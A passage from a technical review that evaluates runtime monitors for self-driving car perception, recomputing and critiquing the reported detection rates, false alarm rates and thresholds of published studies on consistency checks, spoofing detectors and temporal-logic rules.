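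At the threshold Keser and Knoll used, the monitor with the highest AUROC, 0.91, missed 21% of the images with an error, whereas a simpler one with an AUROC of 0.89 missed only 6%. They do not report the false alarm rate of either monitor, so we don't know how many false alarms came with the extra detections.

Keser and Knoll attribute some false alarms to gaps in KITTI's labels. In one example, the monitor flagged an image with unlabelled distant vehicles, and in another, an image with an unlabelled bicycle. But the detector had found these objects, so labelling them would not have revealed a miss. Both alarms would still have been false unless the detector had also missed another unlabelled object.

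### Artificial faults in tracked objects

The monitor by Fertig and colleagues checks tracks from the object list and needs no examples of errors. Its training method, called a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), hides four time steps of a track from a network. A slowly updated copy of the network receives the whole track and turns each time step into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The first network has to predict the embeddings of the hidden steps, which requires learning how position, speed and heading normally change together.

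Once trained, the network summarises each track in 32 numbers. A standard outlier detector compares this summary with those of 18,253 training tracks and gives unusual tracks a high score.

For the test, Fertig and colleagues added their artificial speed jumps to tracks produced by FocalFormer3D, a lidar-based method. The AUROC was 0.877. The last two columns below apply the published rates to 10,000 tracks of which 100 are faulty:

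| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.4% | 23 | 99 |
| 5% | 52.9% | 53 | 495 |
| 52.8% | 95% | 95 | 5,227 |

Even with a high AUROC, catching nearly all the faults means flagging more than half of the normal tracks. Stricter settings, which flag fewer tracks, are more useful. Fertig and colleagues want the car to send flagged tracks to its manufacturer for later analysis, and missing three quarters of the faults may be acceptable for that purpose if there are few enough alarms to review.

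The artificial faults may be easier to find than real ones. A jump of 5 metres per second between time steps half a second apart implies an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, which is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. A handwritten limit on acceleration might catch many such jumps. Fertig and colleagues compared their monitor only with outlier detectors applied directly to the track data, the best of which had an AUROC of 0.698.

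The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because Fertig and colleagues treat every unaltered track as normal, although these tracks came from a real tracker and may contain errors. If the monitor flagged a real identity switch in one of them, the test would count it as a false alarm. The training tracks came from the same tracker, so the monitor may also have learned to accept the tracker's more common errors.

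### Predicting misses from weather and light

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor that predicts missed objects from driving conditions. For each camera image, it uses the weather, road type and time of day, and the image's brightness, contrast, clearness and blur. It does not use the detector's boxes.

The monitor groups similar conditions around a typical example, such as a clear day on a city street. An image belongs to a group to a degree, which is what "fuzzy" means here:

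membership = 1 / (1 + distance² / spread²)

The distance measures how much the conditions in the image differ from those in the group's typical example, and the spread measures how varied the group is. Membership is 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 when the distance equals the spread. Each group has a rule that predicts whether the detector will miss something. From 6,127 Berkeley DeepDrive images, the monitor learned ten groups and linked two of them to misses by the YOLOv5 detector. The typical example was a dark, low-contrast city street on a clear night for one group and an overcast city street in daytime for the other.

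Engineers can read these rules and use them to decide where a car may drive itself, which was the main aim of the work. Salvi and colleagues took 2,626 other images, excluded those with conditions like the two examples, and tested the monitor on the remaining 87%.

They report the results with three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. These measures can give dangerous errors more weight, but Salvi and colleagues count every image equally. Safety gain is then the share of all images in which the monitor caught a miss, residual hazard the share with a miss that it did not catch, and availability cost the share with a false alarm. The familiar rates follow from these:

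detection rate = safety gain / (safety gain + residual hazard)

false alarm rate = availability cost / (1 − safety gain − residual hazard)

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 4% | 2.5% |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 7% | 9% |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 47% | 35% |
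| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 39% | 40% |
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 51% | 39% |

The fuzzy monitor has few false alarms because it hardly ever raises an alarm. Salvi and colleagues had already removed the conditions in which the detector is unreliable, but by their figures, about 41% of the remaining images still contained a missed object. This weakens their argument that the monitor had few misses left to detect.

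The comparison between monitors is also doubtful. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the share of images with a miss, which a monitor cannot change. Guerin and colleagues show that the sum must so be the same for every monitor tested on the same data, but here it ranges from 0.396 to 0.475. Random alarms should flag images with and without a miss equally often, but the rates are 51% and 39%. Either the monitors were not all tested on the same images or some of the figures are wrong.

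In a further test, Salvi and colleagues counted only hazardous misses, meaning those involving a stopped car ahead. About 11 images contained one. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them and raised false alarms in 3.2% of all images. This result does not support the claim that the monitor protects against hazardous misses, but the sample is too small to show that it could never catch one.

A monitor that relies only on conditions such as lighting is unlikely to be good enough. If two images show the same street in the same light, and the detector misses a cyclist in only one, the fuzzy monitor has almost no basis for telling the images apart.

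### The nearest result for consistency checks

Neither Hekmatnejad and colleagues nor Balakrishnan and colleagues report a detection rate or a false alarm rate for their temporal-logic rules. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) report both rates for checks on lidar data and motion, but they tested the checks at fixed settings and on errors they had inserted themselves.

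*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to giving a full curve. It uses two consistency checks to look for missed cars. The first uses a tracker to follow each detected car into the next image. If no detection there overlaps the tracked box by at least half, the car is a candidate miss. The second uses two side-by-side cameras. It shifts each detection from the right image to its expected place in the left one, and if no detection there matches, the car is also a candidate miss.

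Some candidates are false, for example because the tracker has drifted or something hides the car from one camera. A classifier therefore scores each candidate by its size, position, confidence and overlap with other boxes. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the detectors, tracker and classifier on images from a computer game and used KITTI's labels only to judge the results:

| Detector | Tracker check: candidates that were real misses | Tracker check: average precision with classifier | Two-camera check: candidates that were real misses | Two-camera check: average precision with classifier |
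|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 65% | 0.87 | 59% | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 71% | 0.92 | 54% | 0.82 |
| RRC | 87% | 0.94 | 81% | 0.88 |

Without the classifier, between 54% and 87% of the candidates were real misses. For most detectors, that is well below the roughly 90% that inspectors found for handwritten checks on other data. In this test, the checks worked better with more accurate detectors. The inconsistencies from RRC, the most accurate of the three on KITTI, were the most likely to be real misses.

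Average precision summarises a curve of precision against recall, but recall here covers only the real misses that appear among the candidates. A car that the detector never finds produces no candidate, so it does not count against the monitor. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot find such cars. They also report no false alarm rate, because they did not count the correct outputs that produced no candidate.

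Their counts give a rough idea of how many of the detector's misses each check overlooks. With RRC on KITTI, the tracker check predicted 1,335 misses and the two-camera check predicted 1,509, with 493 in common, for a total of 2,351 distinct misses. If all of these were real, the tracker check caught at most 57% of the detector's misses and the two-camera check at most 64%. Both shares would be lower if there were misses that neither check caught.

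Researchers could draw similar curves for temporal-logic rules by varying the confidence thresholds or using TQTL's margins as scores. But the curves might end well short of 95% recall, because a rule about detected objects cannot find an object that was never detected, whatever the threshold. Comparing the two detectors that Cao and colleagues ran would give a curve that stops at 50% recall, so it would have no false alarm rate at 95%.

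## Do monitors catch faults and attacks that experimenters introduce?

Monitors catch most of the faults that experimenters introduce, and in some tests all of them. But these faults tend to be sudden, large or confined to one sensor, which makes them easier to notice than many of the errors that detectors make on their own.

A researcher who inserts a fault knows when it begins and which object it affects, so the detection rate is easy to calculate. Inserting faults also gives researchers enough examples of rare events to study. For instance, a program can simulate thousands of cases of a lidar slipping out of position, which may seldom happen on the road.

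Some inserted faults imitate deliberate attacks on perception. An attack can make a detector report an object that isn't there, miss a real one, or get an object's class or position wrong. Detectors also make all these errors without being attacked, so a monitor that catches attacks might catch ordinary errors too.

### Ten difficult scenes for Apollo

In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) tested monitors on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in the LGSVL driving simulator. They built ten scenes likely to make Apollo fail, without altering its output, and varied the weather and time of day. In one, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck. In another, an overturned truck blocks the lane, as in a real accident in Taiwan. In a third, two turkeys walk into the road.

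Apollo has separate detectors for camera, lidar and radar, and a fusion module that combines their results. That makes four object lists and six ways to pair them. The monitor applies three tests to each pair:

- Do both lists contain the same number of objects in the area they both cover?
- Are matching objects less than 2.5 metres apart?
- Do matching objects have the same class?

The first test can miss errors because it checks only the count, which is still right if the camera detector misses a pedestrian and also reports a ghost object. The second test may catch this error if it pairs the ghost with the lidar detector's pedestrian and finds them too far apart.

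Antonante and colleagues use a diagnostic graph to work out which list is wrong when a test fails. The graph links each possible fault to the tests it could cause to fail. An algorithm then searches for the combination of faults that best explains the results of all 18 tests.

The monitor ran these tests every 0.3 seconds. Each time, it had to decide which of 16 faults were present: three for each object list and one for each module. Antonante and colleagues used the simulator's record as ground truth and compared several methods on 165 test samples:

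| Method | Accuracy over all 16 faults | Accuracy on whether any object list is faulty | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph, which learns from examples how faults and test results go together | 93.3% | 88.5% | 0.8 ms |
| Find the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests | 91.1% | 89.1% | 3.3 ms |
| Blame the less reliable module in each failed test | 92.4% | 89.1% | 0.1 ms |
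| Blame everything that a failed test could point to | 84.9% | 89.1% | 0.1 ms |

The factor graph was best at naming faults, but it beat a fixed ranking of the modules by less than one percentage point. Its score of 93.3% obscures many misses, because most of the 16 faults are absent at any moment and each absent fault that the monitor leaves out counts as correct. Antonante and colleagues report a recall of 67% and a precision of 85% for the factor graph, so it failed to name about a third of the faults that were present.

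If the car needs only an alarm, the simple methods work just as well as the factor graph. They were right on 147 of the 165 samples, and the factor graph was right on 146. The simple methods raise an alarm whenever any test fails, while the factor graph sometimes treats a failed test as a mistake.

Another version of the monitor also compared each list with the one before it. This raised the best precision for faults in the object lists from about 90% to 97%, but the factor graph's overall accuracy rose only to 93.6%. It took 2.5 milliseconds per sample, still less than 1% of the 300 milliseconds between checks.

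The test samples came from the same ten scenes as the training samples, so these figures are weak evidence of how the factor graph would perform in unfamiliar situations.

### Seven seconds before the deer

Antonante and colleagues built another scene, which they kept out of the training data. A deer crosses a straight road in front of the car. The radar detects it but the camera detector does not, so their object lists differ and the monitor raises an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car is travelling at 8.4 metres per second, about 30 km/h, and needs 1.4 seconds to stop.

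The alarm then stopped while the car was still approaching the deer. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but both the lidar detector and the camera detector missed it. Because both detectors returned empty lists, no test failed. The alarm returned when the deer came back into the radar's view. A planner that braked at the first alarm would have had plenty of time, but one that sped up again whenever the alarm stopped might not have.

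In ten runs of this scene in different light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, and the monitor raised no false alarms. Because there were only ten runs, the true share of runs with a false alarm could still be as high as 28%. Antonante and colleagues calculated that the car could have stopped, but the alarm was not connected to the brakes, so a closed-loop test would be needed to confirm this.

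### A fake car has no past

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) tested a monitor meant to detect fake objects that an attacker creates in lidar data. The researchers added one fake object, about eight metres ahead of the car, to each of 362 frames from a ten-scene sample of nuScenes.

The monitor relies on real objects rarely appearing suddenly. A neural network called MotionNet receives the previous 20 lidar frames, about one second of driving, and predicts the current frame as a grid seen from above, in which each cell has a class such as "vehicle", "pedestrian" or "background". The monitor lays the detector's box over this grid and flags the object if the most common class inside the box differs from the detector's. A fake car is absent from the earlier frames, so its box should contain mostly background.

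You and colleagues tested the monitor with two lidar detectors, counting only the fake objects that each detector had reported:

| Fake object | Flagged with PointPillars | Flagged with SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 348 of 353 (99%) | 343 of 349 (98%) |
| Pedestrian | 185 of 325 (57%) | 75 of 158 (47%) |
| Cyclist | 324 of 341 (95%) | 157 of 343 (46%) |

They blame MotionNet for the weaker results on pedestrians and cyclists, because it often gets these classes wrong. The monitor's recall for cars was about 92%, which they say covers both fake and genuine objects. They don't report a separate false alarm rate.

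The 95% for cyclists may overstate the monitor's performance. On unaltered frames, MotionNet agreed with the detectors in more than 80% of the cells inside car boxes but in less than 10% of those inside cyclist boxes. Under the rule described above, the monitor would flag most of these cyclist boxes even though nobody had tampered with the data. This is hard to reconcile with the reported cyclist recall of 94% or higher, and the published results don't explain the discrepancy.

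You et al. report that their system runs at 41 frames per second with the PointPillars detector, and that the check takes 5 of the 24 milliseconds spent on each frame. The SECOND detector alone takes 50 milliseconds per frame, so the system would run at about 18 frames per second with it.

Each fake object lasted for a single frame. If one stayed for a second, it would appear in all 20 frames that MotionNet receives and would have a history like a real object's. You et al. left these longer attacks to future work. They also expect the check to miss a hidden object if it stays hidden as the car approaches.

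### A real car blocks the laser

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) presents CARLO, a monitor that looks for fake cars using a single lidar frame. A real car blocks laser light, so the lidar should record few points behind it and little empty space inside its bounding box. When the car is fake, many beams pass through the space it appears to occupy.

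CARLO first calculates what share of the laser points in the direction of the box lie behind it. This takes about 5 milliseconds per box and settles the clear cases. For the rest, CARLO divides the box into small cells and measures how many the laser has shown to be empty. This second test separates real from fake cars better but takes around 100 milliseconds. Using it only for doubtful boxes brings the average to 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle. At ten frames per second, checking twelve vehicles one at a time would still take up the whole 100 milliseconds between frames.

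On KITTI, CARLO flagged about 95% of the fake cars, and at least 99.5% of its alarms were correct. At these rates, 1,000 frames with one fake car each would produce about 950 correct alarms and five false ones. Without an attack, the five false alarms would remain, or one every 20 seconds at ten frames per second. Sun and colleagues checked the false alarms by hand and found that all were triggered by real vehicles at least 40 metres away, too far to affect what the car did next.

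CARLO also removed some ghost objects that no attack had caused, such as a flower bed that a detector had reported as a vehicle. Without them, PointPillars' average precision for moderately difficult cars was 78.6%, compared with 76.9% on the original data without CARLO. The gain shows that a monitor designed against attacks can also find ordinary errors, but Sun and colleagues don't say how many ordinary ghosts there were or what share CARLO caught.

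### Does it move like a pedestrian?

Another kind of attack makes the detector misclassify a real object. PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a neural network to check whether an object's last ten bounding boxes change as expected for its assigned class. A car labeled as a pedestrian will probably move too fast or have a box of the wrong shape.

Unlike the rule against class changes, this check could in principle catch an object that has the wrong class in every frame. *FlyTrap* (2025) reports the original results as a 99% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. If one track in a thousand had the wrong class, those rates would produce about 50 false alarms for each correct alarm.

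*FlyTrap* presents an attack on camera systems that follow a single target. PercepGuard detected this attack 2.8% of the time, less often than it raises false alarms on normal data.

### Two models, one image

A monitor can also compare two models that process the same camera image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, paired an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. A box and an outline agree if they overlap enough and have the same class. If D is the share of the detector's boxes that agree with an outline, and S the share of outlines that agree with a box, then:

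consistency score = 2 × D × S / (D + S)

Suppose the detector outputs ten objects, the segmentation model outputs eight, and six objects appear in both outputs. Then D is 0.6, S is 0.75 and the score is 0.67. The monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

Chen and colleagues took 1,000 images from Berkeley DeepDrive and disturbed them in ways that made one model in each pair fail. The AUROC was above 0.85 for all 30 pairs and reached 0.999 for the best ones. When they tuned the disturbance so that both models would make matching errors, the AUROC fell to 0.95 for the pair they tested.

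These disturbances were severe. One reduced a detector's average precision from 30.2% to 0.18%. Weaker disturbances did less harm but were harder for the monitor to detect.

Like the test by Fertig and colleagues, this one treats all unaltered data as normal. But the detectors had an average precision of around 30%, so they must have made errors in many of the undisturbed images. A high AUROC here means that the monitor can tell disturbed images from undisturbed ones, but not necessarily wrong output from correct output.

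### A perfect score on familiar faults

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reports a perfect result in CARLA. Its monitor is for cars that turn sensor data directly into driving commands, so it has no object list to check. It uses a neural network that takes two successive frames from three cameras with overlapping views and learns how the images normally fit together.

The experimenters blurred the images, added coloured stripes, or made small changes that cause detectors to report objects that are not there. The monitor classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, with no missed disturbances and no false alarms. It took 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

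The monitor was tested on a different route from the one used for training, but with the same three disturbances. Its perfect score therefore doesn't show that it would notice a fourth kind of fault, such as a dirty lens or a failing camera. Sahu and colleagues also tried statistical methods that were given no examples of disturbed images. These methods recognised every blurred image but none of the images with the changes that cause ghost objects.

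### A wooden pedestrian and a model car

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, published in December 2024 by Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues at Clausthal University of Technology, describes a monitor that, like the agree assertion, checks whether a camera and a lidar report the same objects. The monitor compares only objects within a zone around the car, whose size and shape depend on the car's speed and steering. Every object in one sensor's list must match an object in the other's, with the same class and a similar size and distance.

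They tested the monitor on a stationary model car, one eighth the size of a real one, in three laboratory scenes:

| Scene | Lidar detects it | Camera detects it | Monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pedestrian outside the zone | Yes | No | Consistent |
| Wooden pedestrian inside the zone | Yes | No | Inconsistent |
| Traffic light inside the zone | Yes | Yes | Consistent |

All three verdicts were as intended, but three static scenes cannot provide a detection rate or false alarm rate. The two lists were also not fully independent, because both detectors used the same type of neural network and the lidar supplied the distances.

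Aslam and colleagues did not include a scene in which both detectors miss the pedestrian. Their published algorithm treats two empty lists as a match, so the monitor would report that the lists are consistent.

### A crooked lidar on Waymo Open

A camera and a lidar can also disagree because one of them has moved. Xia, Fadadu and colleagues (2024), at the self-driving truck company Aurora, study this problem in *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles*. They point out that if a sensor turns by 5 milliradians, less than a third of a degree, an object 450 metres away appears 2.25 metres from its true position, enough to put it in the wrong lane.

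Their neural network detects objects and also estimates how far the lidar has turned relative to the camera. To train it, they rotated the lidar points by known angles, up to five degrees on Waymo Open. The estimates were off by an average of 0.07 degrees for turns to the left or right, 0.25 for tilts up or down, and 0.31 for sideways rolls. An earlier method had smaller errors for tilt and roll but a larger one for turns, though its averages covered only 60 frames, compared with 30,000 for the new network.

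Training on rotated data also made the detector less sensitive to misalignment. On Waymo Open, rotating the lidar points lowered an ordinary detector's score for finding objects in the image from 0.693 to 0.640. The new detector's score fell only from 0.712 to 0.698.

Xia and colleagues measured alarms only on their own company's data, where the monitor had to report any rotation of more than 0.1 degrees. Its precision was 98.6% and its recall 96.5%. But they drew the rotations evenly between −1 and 1 degree in steps of 0.1, so six out of seven were above the limit, and a monitor that always raised an alarm would have had a precision of about 86%. If they counted each direction of rotation separately, their figures imply a false alarm rate of about 8%.

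The Waymo Open results show how accurately a network can measure a sensor's misalignment. They don't include a detection rate or a false alarm rate, and the experiments didn't test whether a monitor can find objects that the perception system missed or reported when they weren't there.

In the company's data, the new detector did better than the old one even on recordings that Xia and colleagues had not altered. They found that the sensors in many of these recordings had already been slightly misaligned without anyone noticing. A test that treated those recordings as fault-free would have counted correct alarms as false alarms.

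### From inserted faults to ordinary errors

A high detection rate on inserted faults applies to ordinary errors only if they produce the same signal for the monitor to detect. For many monitors, that signal is a sudden change. A false detection that lasts one frame is easy to recognise because the frames before it are normal. But if a detector misses a dark parked car in every frame, the car never has a track, so there is no change to break a temporal rule.

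Suppose a detector misses 100 cars, of which 30 disappear for a few frames and 70 never appear in its output. A temporal monitor that catches 98% of the disappearances and none of the cars that never appear will find about 29 of the 100. Its detection rate is 98% in a test that only makes cars disappear, but 29% on the detector's own errors. The 30/70 split is invented. The true split differs between detectors, and a test with inserted faults cannot measure it.

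Comparing sensors avoids this problem, because a detector that keeps missing an object still disagrees with the others. But experimenters usually disturb one sensor and leave the others working, so the monitor always has a correct output to compare with. On the road, however, several detectors can miss the same object, as they did with the deer and with almost a third of the objects that Cao and colleagues counted in nuScenes.

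Inserted faults are not always easier to catch than a detector's ordinary errors, because an attacker can choose an error that the monitor is bad at noticing. The *FlyTrap* attack was designed this way to evade PercepGuard. Brief faults can also be harmful. When Sahu and colleagues blurred the camera images in one frame out of eleven, the driving score of one system on their CARLA route fell from 100 to 36.

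Of the monitors tested on inserted faults, CARLO is the most likely to work on ordinary errors too. Laser beams pass through a ghost car whether an attacker or the detector created it, and however many frames it lasts. The flower bed is direct evidence of this. But CARLO checks only objects that the detector has reported, so its 95% figure doesn't cover missed objects.

Some evidence also suggests that methods perform better on artificial errors than on real ones. Penquitt and colleagues found this for label errors on KITTI, and the Apollo experiments, which used the software's own errors, are consistent with it. Most methods in those experiments had a recall of just over 80% when they only had to detect that something was wrong, compared with 95% or more for the best results on inserted faults. The monitors and data differ too much for this gap to measure the effect of inserting faults,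 but it is a reason not to expect 98% on the road.

Researchers can test a monitor on common errors without inserting faults, by running a detector on labelled recordings and scoring the monitor on the detector's actual mistakes. Inserted faults are most useful for events with too few recorded examples, such as attacks or a lidar that slips during a drive. Tests that use them should include faults that begin before the recording does, grow slowly or affect two sensors at once.

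## How much do the results depend on thresholds, frame rates and object identities?

A small change to a threshold, the frame rate or the numbering of objects can trigger or suppress an alarm, even when the detector's boxes stay the same. Researchers seldom explain the thresholds in their handwritten rules, and none of the four studies in the table below reports how the alarms would change with other thresholds.

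### Where the numbers come from

| Check | Hand-set number | Reason for the number | Other values tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent detections, Balakrishnan and colleagues | Confidence above 0.8 now and above 0.7 in the previous frame | None | No |
| Consistent detections, image margins | Four distances from the edges, printed only as symbols | To ignore objects that leave the view | No |
| Overlap with the previous box, Balakrishnan and colleagues | 30% | None | No |
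| Steady pedestrian, Hekmatnejad and colleagues | Confidence above 0.8, then above 0.7 for one second | None | No |
| Overlap with later boxes, Hekmatnejad and colleagues | 10%, up to three frames later | None | No |
| Vanished object, Hekmatnejad and colleagues | Four image margins and, in one version, a distance limit, all printed only as symbols | None | No |
| Flicker and appear, Kang and colleagues | A time window, with no value for the street video | The user picks one to suit the task | No |
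| Camera against lidar, Aslam and colleagues | Limits on differences in distance, width and height, and on the age of a detection, without values | Hazard analysis in one passage, empirical tests in another | No |

Two papers use the figures 0.8 and 0.7, but the papers share three authors, so their agreement is not independent support for these figures. Both papers use the rules mainly to show what a logic can express, and almost any numbers would serve that purpose.

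The numbers matter more if an engineer copies them to another car. Confidence scores differ between detectors, so a score of 0.8 may be common for one and rare for another. In the six KITTI frames that Hekmatnejad and colleagues studied, only six of SqueezeDet's 20 boxes scored above 0.8, and all six surrounded the same car. PerceMon's rule for consistent detections would therefore have ignored every pedestrian and cyclist in those frames.

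Kang and colleagues took the time window for their medical check from European guidelines, which require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The check flags a diagnosis that switches back and forth within 30 seconds. They cite no comparable guideline for how long a car may disappear from a video.

### One parked car at two frame rates

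A rule that flags a box when it overlaps its previous position by less than 30% can flag correct detections if the frame rate is too low. Suppose the camera car drives at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) past a parked car that is 4.5 metres long. In a view from above, centred on the camera car, the parked car's box slides backwards at that speed. At ten frames per second, the box moves one metre between frames, so 3.5 of its 4.5 metres, or 78%, still overlap its previous position, and the rule accepts it. At two frames per second, the box moves five metres, so it no longer overlaps its previous position and the rule flags it, even though the detection is correct.

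For an object that moves along its own length:

overlap = 1 − relative speed / (frame rate × length)

If the result is negative, the overlap is zero.

| Object | Relative speed | Overlap at 10 frames per second | Overlap at 2 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, slightly slower | 2 m/s | 96% | 78% |
| Parked car | 10 m/s | 78% | 0% |
| Oncoming car, both at 60 km/h | 33 m/s | 26% | 0% |
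| Standing pedestrian, box 0.6 m long | 10 m/s | 0% | 0% |

For a 4.5-metre car, the 30% rule starts to flag correct boxes at a relative speed of 31.5 metres per second if the monitor receives ten frames per second, and at 6.3 metres per second if it receives two. Even at ten frames per second, the rule would still flag correct boxes for the oncoming car and the pedestrian.

PerceMon applies its 30% rule to boxes in the camera image, where a box's shift also depends on the object's distance and direction. The box of a distant car straight ahead barely moves, while the box of a parked car close to one side sweeps across the image. Lowering the percentage would help only up to a point, since any limit above zero rejects two boxes that don't overlap. A better remedy is to use the camera car's speed to predict where a parked car's box should be and compare the new box with that prediction.

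Low frame rates cause a different problem for the flicker check, which is why Kang and colleagues did not run it on nuScenes. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second behind a parked van might be hidden for about 0.64 seconds. At ten frames per second, she is missing from six or seven frames, which is easy to distinguish from a detector losing her for one. At two frames per second, she is missing from one or two frames, as she would be if the detector had briefly failed, so no time window can separate the two cases.

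This limit comes from the labelled frames, not the sensors. The flicker check needs no labels, so researchers could run it on all the camera frames and inspect its alarms by eye, as Kang and colleagues did with the street video.

Time stamps can change what a monitor flags. Hekmatnejad and colleagues stamped their six KITTI frames at 25 per second, although KITTI records ten. Their rule against falling confidence has an exception for frame rates below ten per second. The rule would still flag the cyclist whose confidence fell from 0.75 to 0.57 if the frames were exactly 0.1 seconds apart, but not if they were 0.104 seconds apart, because the rate would then be 9.6 per second and the exception would apply.

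### Rules that hold because their condition never applied

Logicians call an "if … then" rule vacuously true when it holds only because its condition is false. A monitor reports the same "true" whether a rule passed a hundred checks or its condition was never met.

The result for the steady-pedestrian rule depends on how its threshold is written. The rule requires any pedestrian detected with confidence above 0.8 to stay above 0.7 for the next second, without touching another object's box. Hekmatnejad and colleagues report that the six KITTI frames satisfy it because no pedestrian exceeded 0.8. The highest score was exactly 0.80, in frame 4. If the rule had said "at least 0.8", it would have applied to this pedestrian and failed in the next frame, where her ID number is assigned to a cyclist. It would have failed even with the correct ID, because her own confidence in that frame was 0.68,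 below the required 0.7.

Lowering the confidence limit slightly from 0.8 also reverses the result. Of the nine pedestrian boxes in the frames, two have a confidence above 0.75 and three above 0.7, and all of these would break the rule. One of them, in frame 3, almost coincides with a box that SqueezeDet labelled as a car. That box is two and a half times as tall as it is wide, so SqueezeDet probably detected the same pedestrian twice. With the limit at 0.8, the rule did not flag this apparent error.

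The rule that a vanished object must be hidden behind another also held, but only because it applied to none of the objects in the six frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues explain that every object was close to an image border, but they don't say how close. One pedestrian stood near the horizontal center of the image, so only the top or bottom margin can have excluded him. A person near the car usually extends almost to the bottom of a KITTI image, so a wide bottom margin can exclude the people the car most needs to detect.

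Researchers could expose such cases by reporting how often each rule's condition applied and how often the rule failed. Finding no violations in 400 checks is evidence about a detector, but a rule that was never checked would have no violations either. The count would also show how many checks are lost under a stricter confidence limit, which may prevent false alarms simply because the monitor checks fewer objects.

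### One pedestrian with three numbers

A third rule that held vacuously did so because of mixed-up identities. If an object moves right, enters the last quarter of the image and then disappears, the rule allows it to reappear within a second only on the right. Hekmatnejad and colleagues took the image to be 1,100 pixels wide, so the last quarter begins at pixel 825. Judging by the positions of the boxes, one pedestrian did exactly what the rule describes:

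| Frame | Her number | Left and right edges of her box (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 861–954 |
| 1 | 3 | 877–972 |
| 2 | 3 | 911–1001 |
| 3 | 5 | 938–998 |
| 4 and 5 | Not reported | – |

She moved right from frame 2 to frame 3 and then vanished. In frame 3, the number 3 belongs to someone near the middle of the image, so object 3 seems to jump 370 pixels to the left. The rule's condition requires a move to the right, so the rule never applied. With correct object numbers, it would have applied and passed, because she had not returned by frame 5.

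Wrong identity numbers can also lead the monitor to accept a disappearance for the wrong reason. With narrower margins and a low enough confidence limit, the vanished-object rule would have applied to pedestrian 4, who is missing from frame 1. The rule accepts her disappearance if her last box overlaps another object's next box. Her last box overlaps the next box of number 3, which is her own box under a new number, so the monitor would wrongly conclude that another object had hidden her.

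Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that a tracker gives each object a number that stays the same across frames. When it doesn't, they suggest that a rule can check for a later box of the same class that overlaps the earlier one. This substitute works only if the frame rate is high enough. At two frames per second, it would fail to match the parked car in the worked example from one frame to the next. It also can't be used in a rule that forbids class changes, because it matches only objects whose class has stayed the same.

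### Broken tracks in Argoverse 2

Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, measured how badly a real tracker breaks up its tracks and how this affects temporal formulas. They searched for traffic events, not perception errors, in 850 recordings of 15 seconds each from Argoverse 2, a dataset of real drives in North American cities.

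The program detects objects in the front camera's images, gives them identity numbers and turns each frame into a scene graph, a network of the objects and their relations, such as "car 1 is in the same lane as the camera car". A formula in linear temporal logic describes an event, and a checker finds the stretches of frames that satisfy it. In the most complete version, positions, speeds and lanes come from the dataset's annotations and maps, but the identity numbers come from the program's tracker.

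The researchers compared that tracker's output with 4,494 reference tracks from the dataset. On average, the tracker produced 1.587 tracks for each reference track. It split 34.1% of the reference tracks into two or more pieces, and the best-matching piece covered only 63.6% of the time an object was in view.

They then compared the events found by the formulas with reference events, which they had derived by applying the same definitions to the dataset's annotations. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect result is 1:

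| Event | Reference events | F1 if the object must be the right one | F1 if any object counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle within 30 m | 1,370 | 0.607 | 0.802 |
| Following a vehicle within 60 m | 1,948 | 0.552 | 0.827 |
| A vehicle cuts in from the right | 64 | 0.855 | 0.855 |

Recall for following within 60 metres rises from 49% to 77% when detections count regardless of which object they identify. So in more than a quarter of the events, the program found the right time span but the wrong vehicle. Ramdhan and colleagues report that these errors were especially common in dense traffic and on streets lined with parked cars.

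Broken tracks may have caused some missed cut-ins even though the score for cut-ins did not change. The cut-in formula requires one vehicle to drive in the next lane, enter the camera car's lane and end up directly ahead. If the vehicle's number changes on the way, neither number completes the sequence, so the program reports no event and even the more lenient score counts the cut-in as missed. The program missed 14 of the 64 cut-ins under both scores. Ramdhan and colleagues found by inspection that broken tracks were a common cause of missed events, but they give no separate count for cut-ins.

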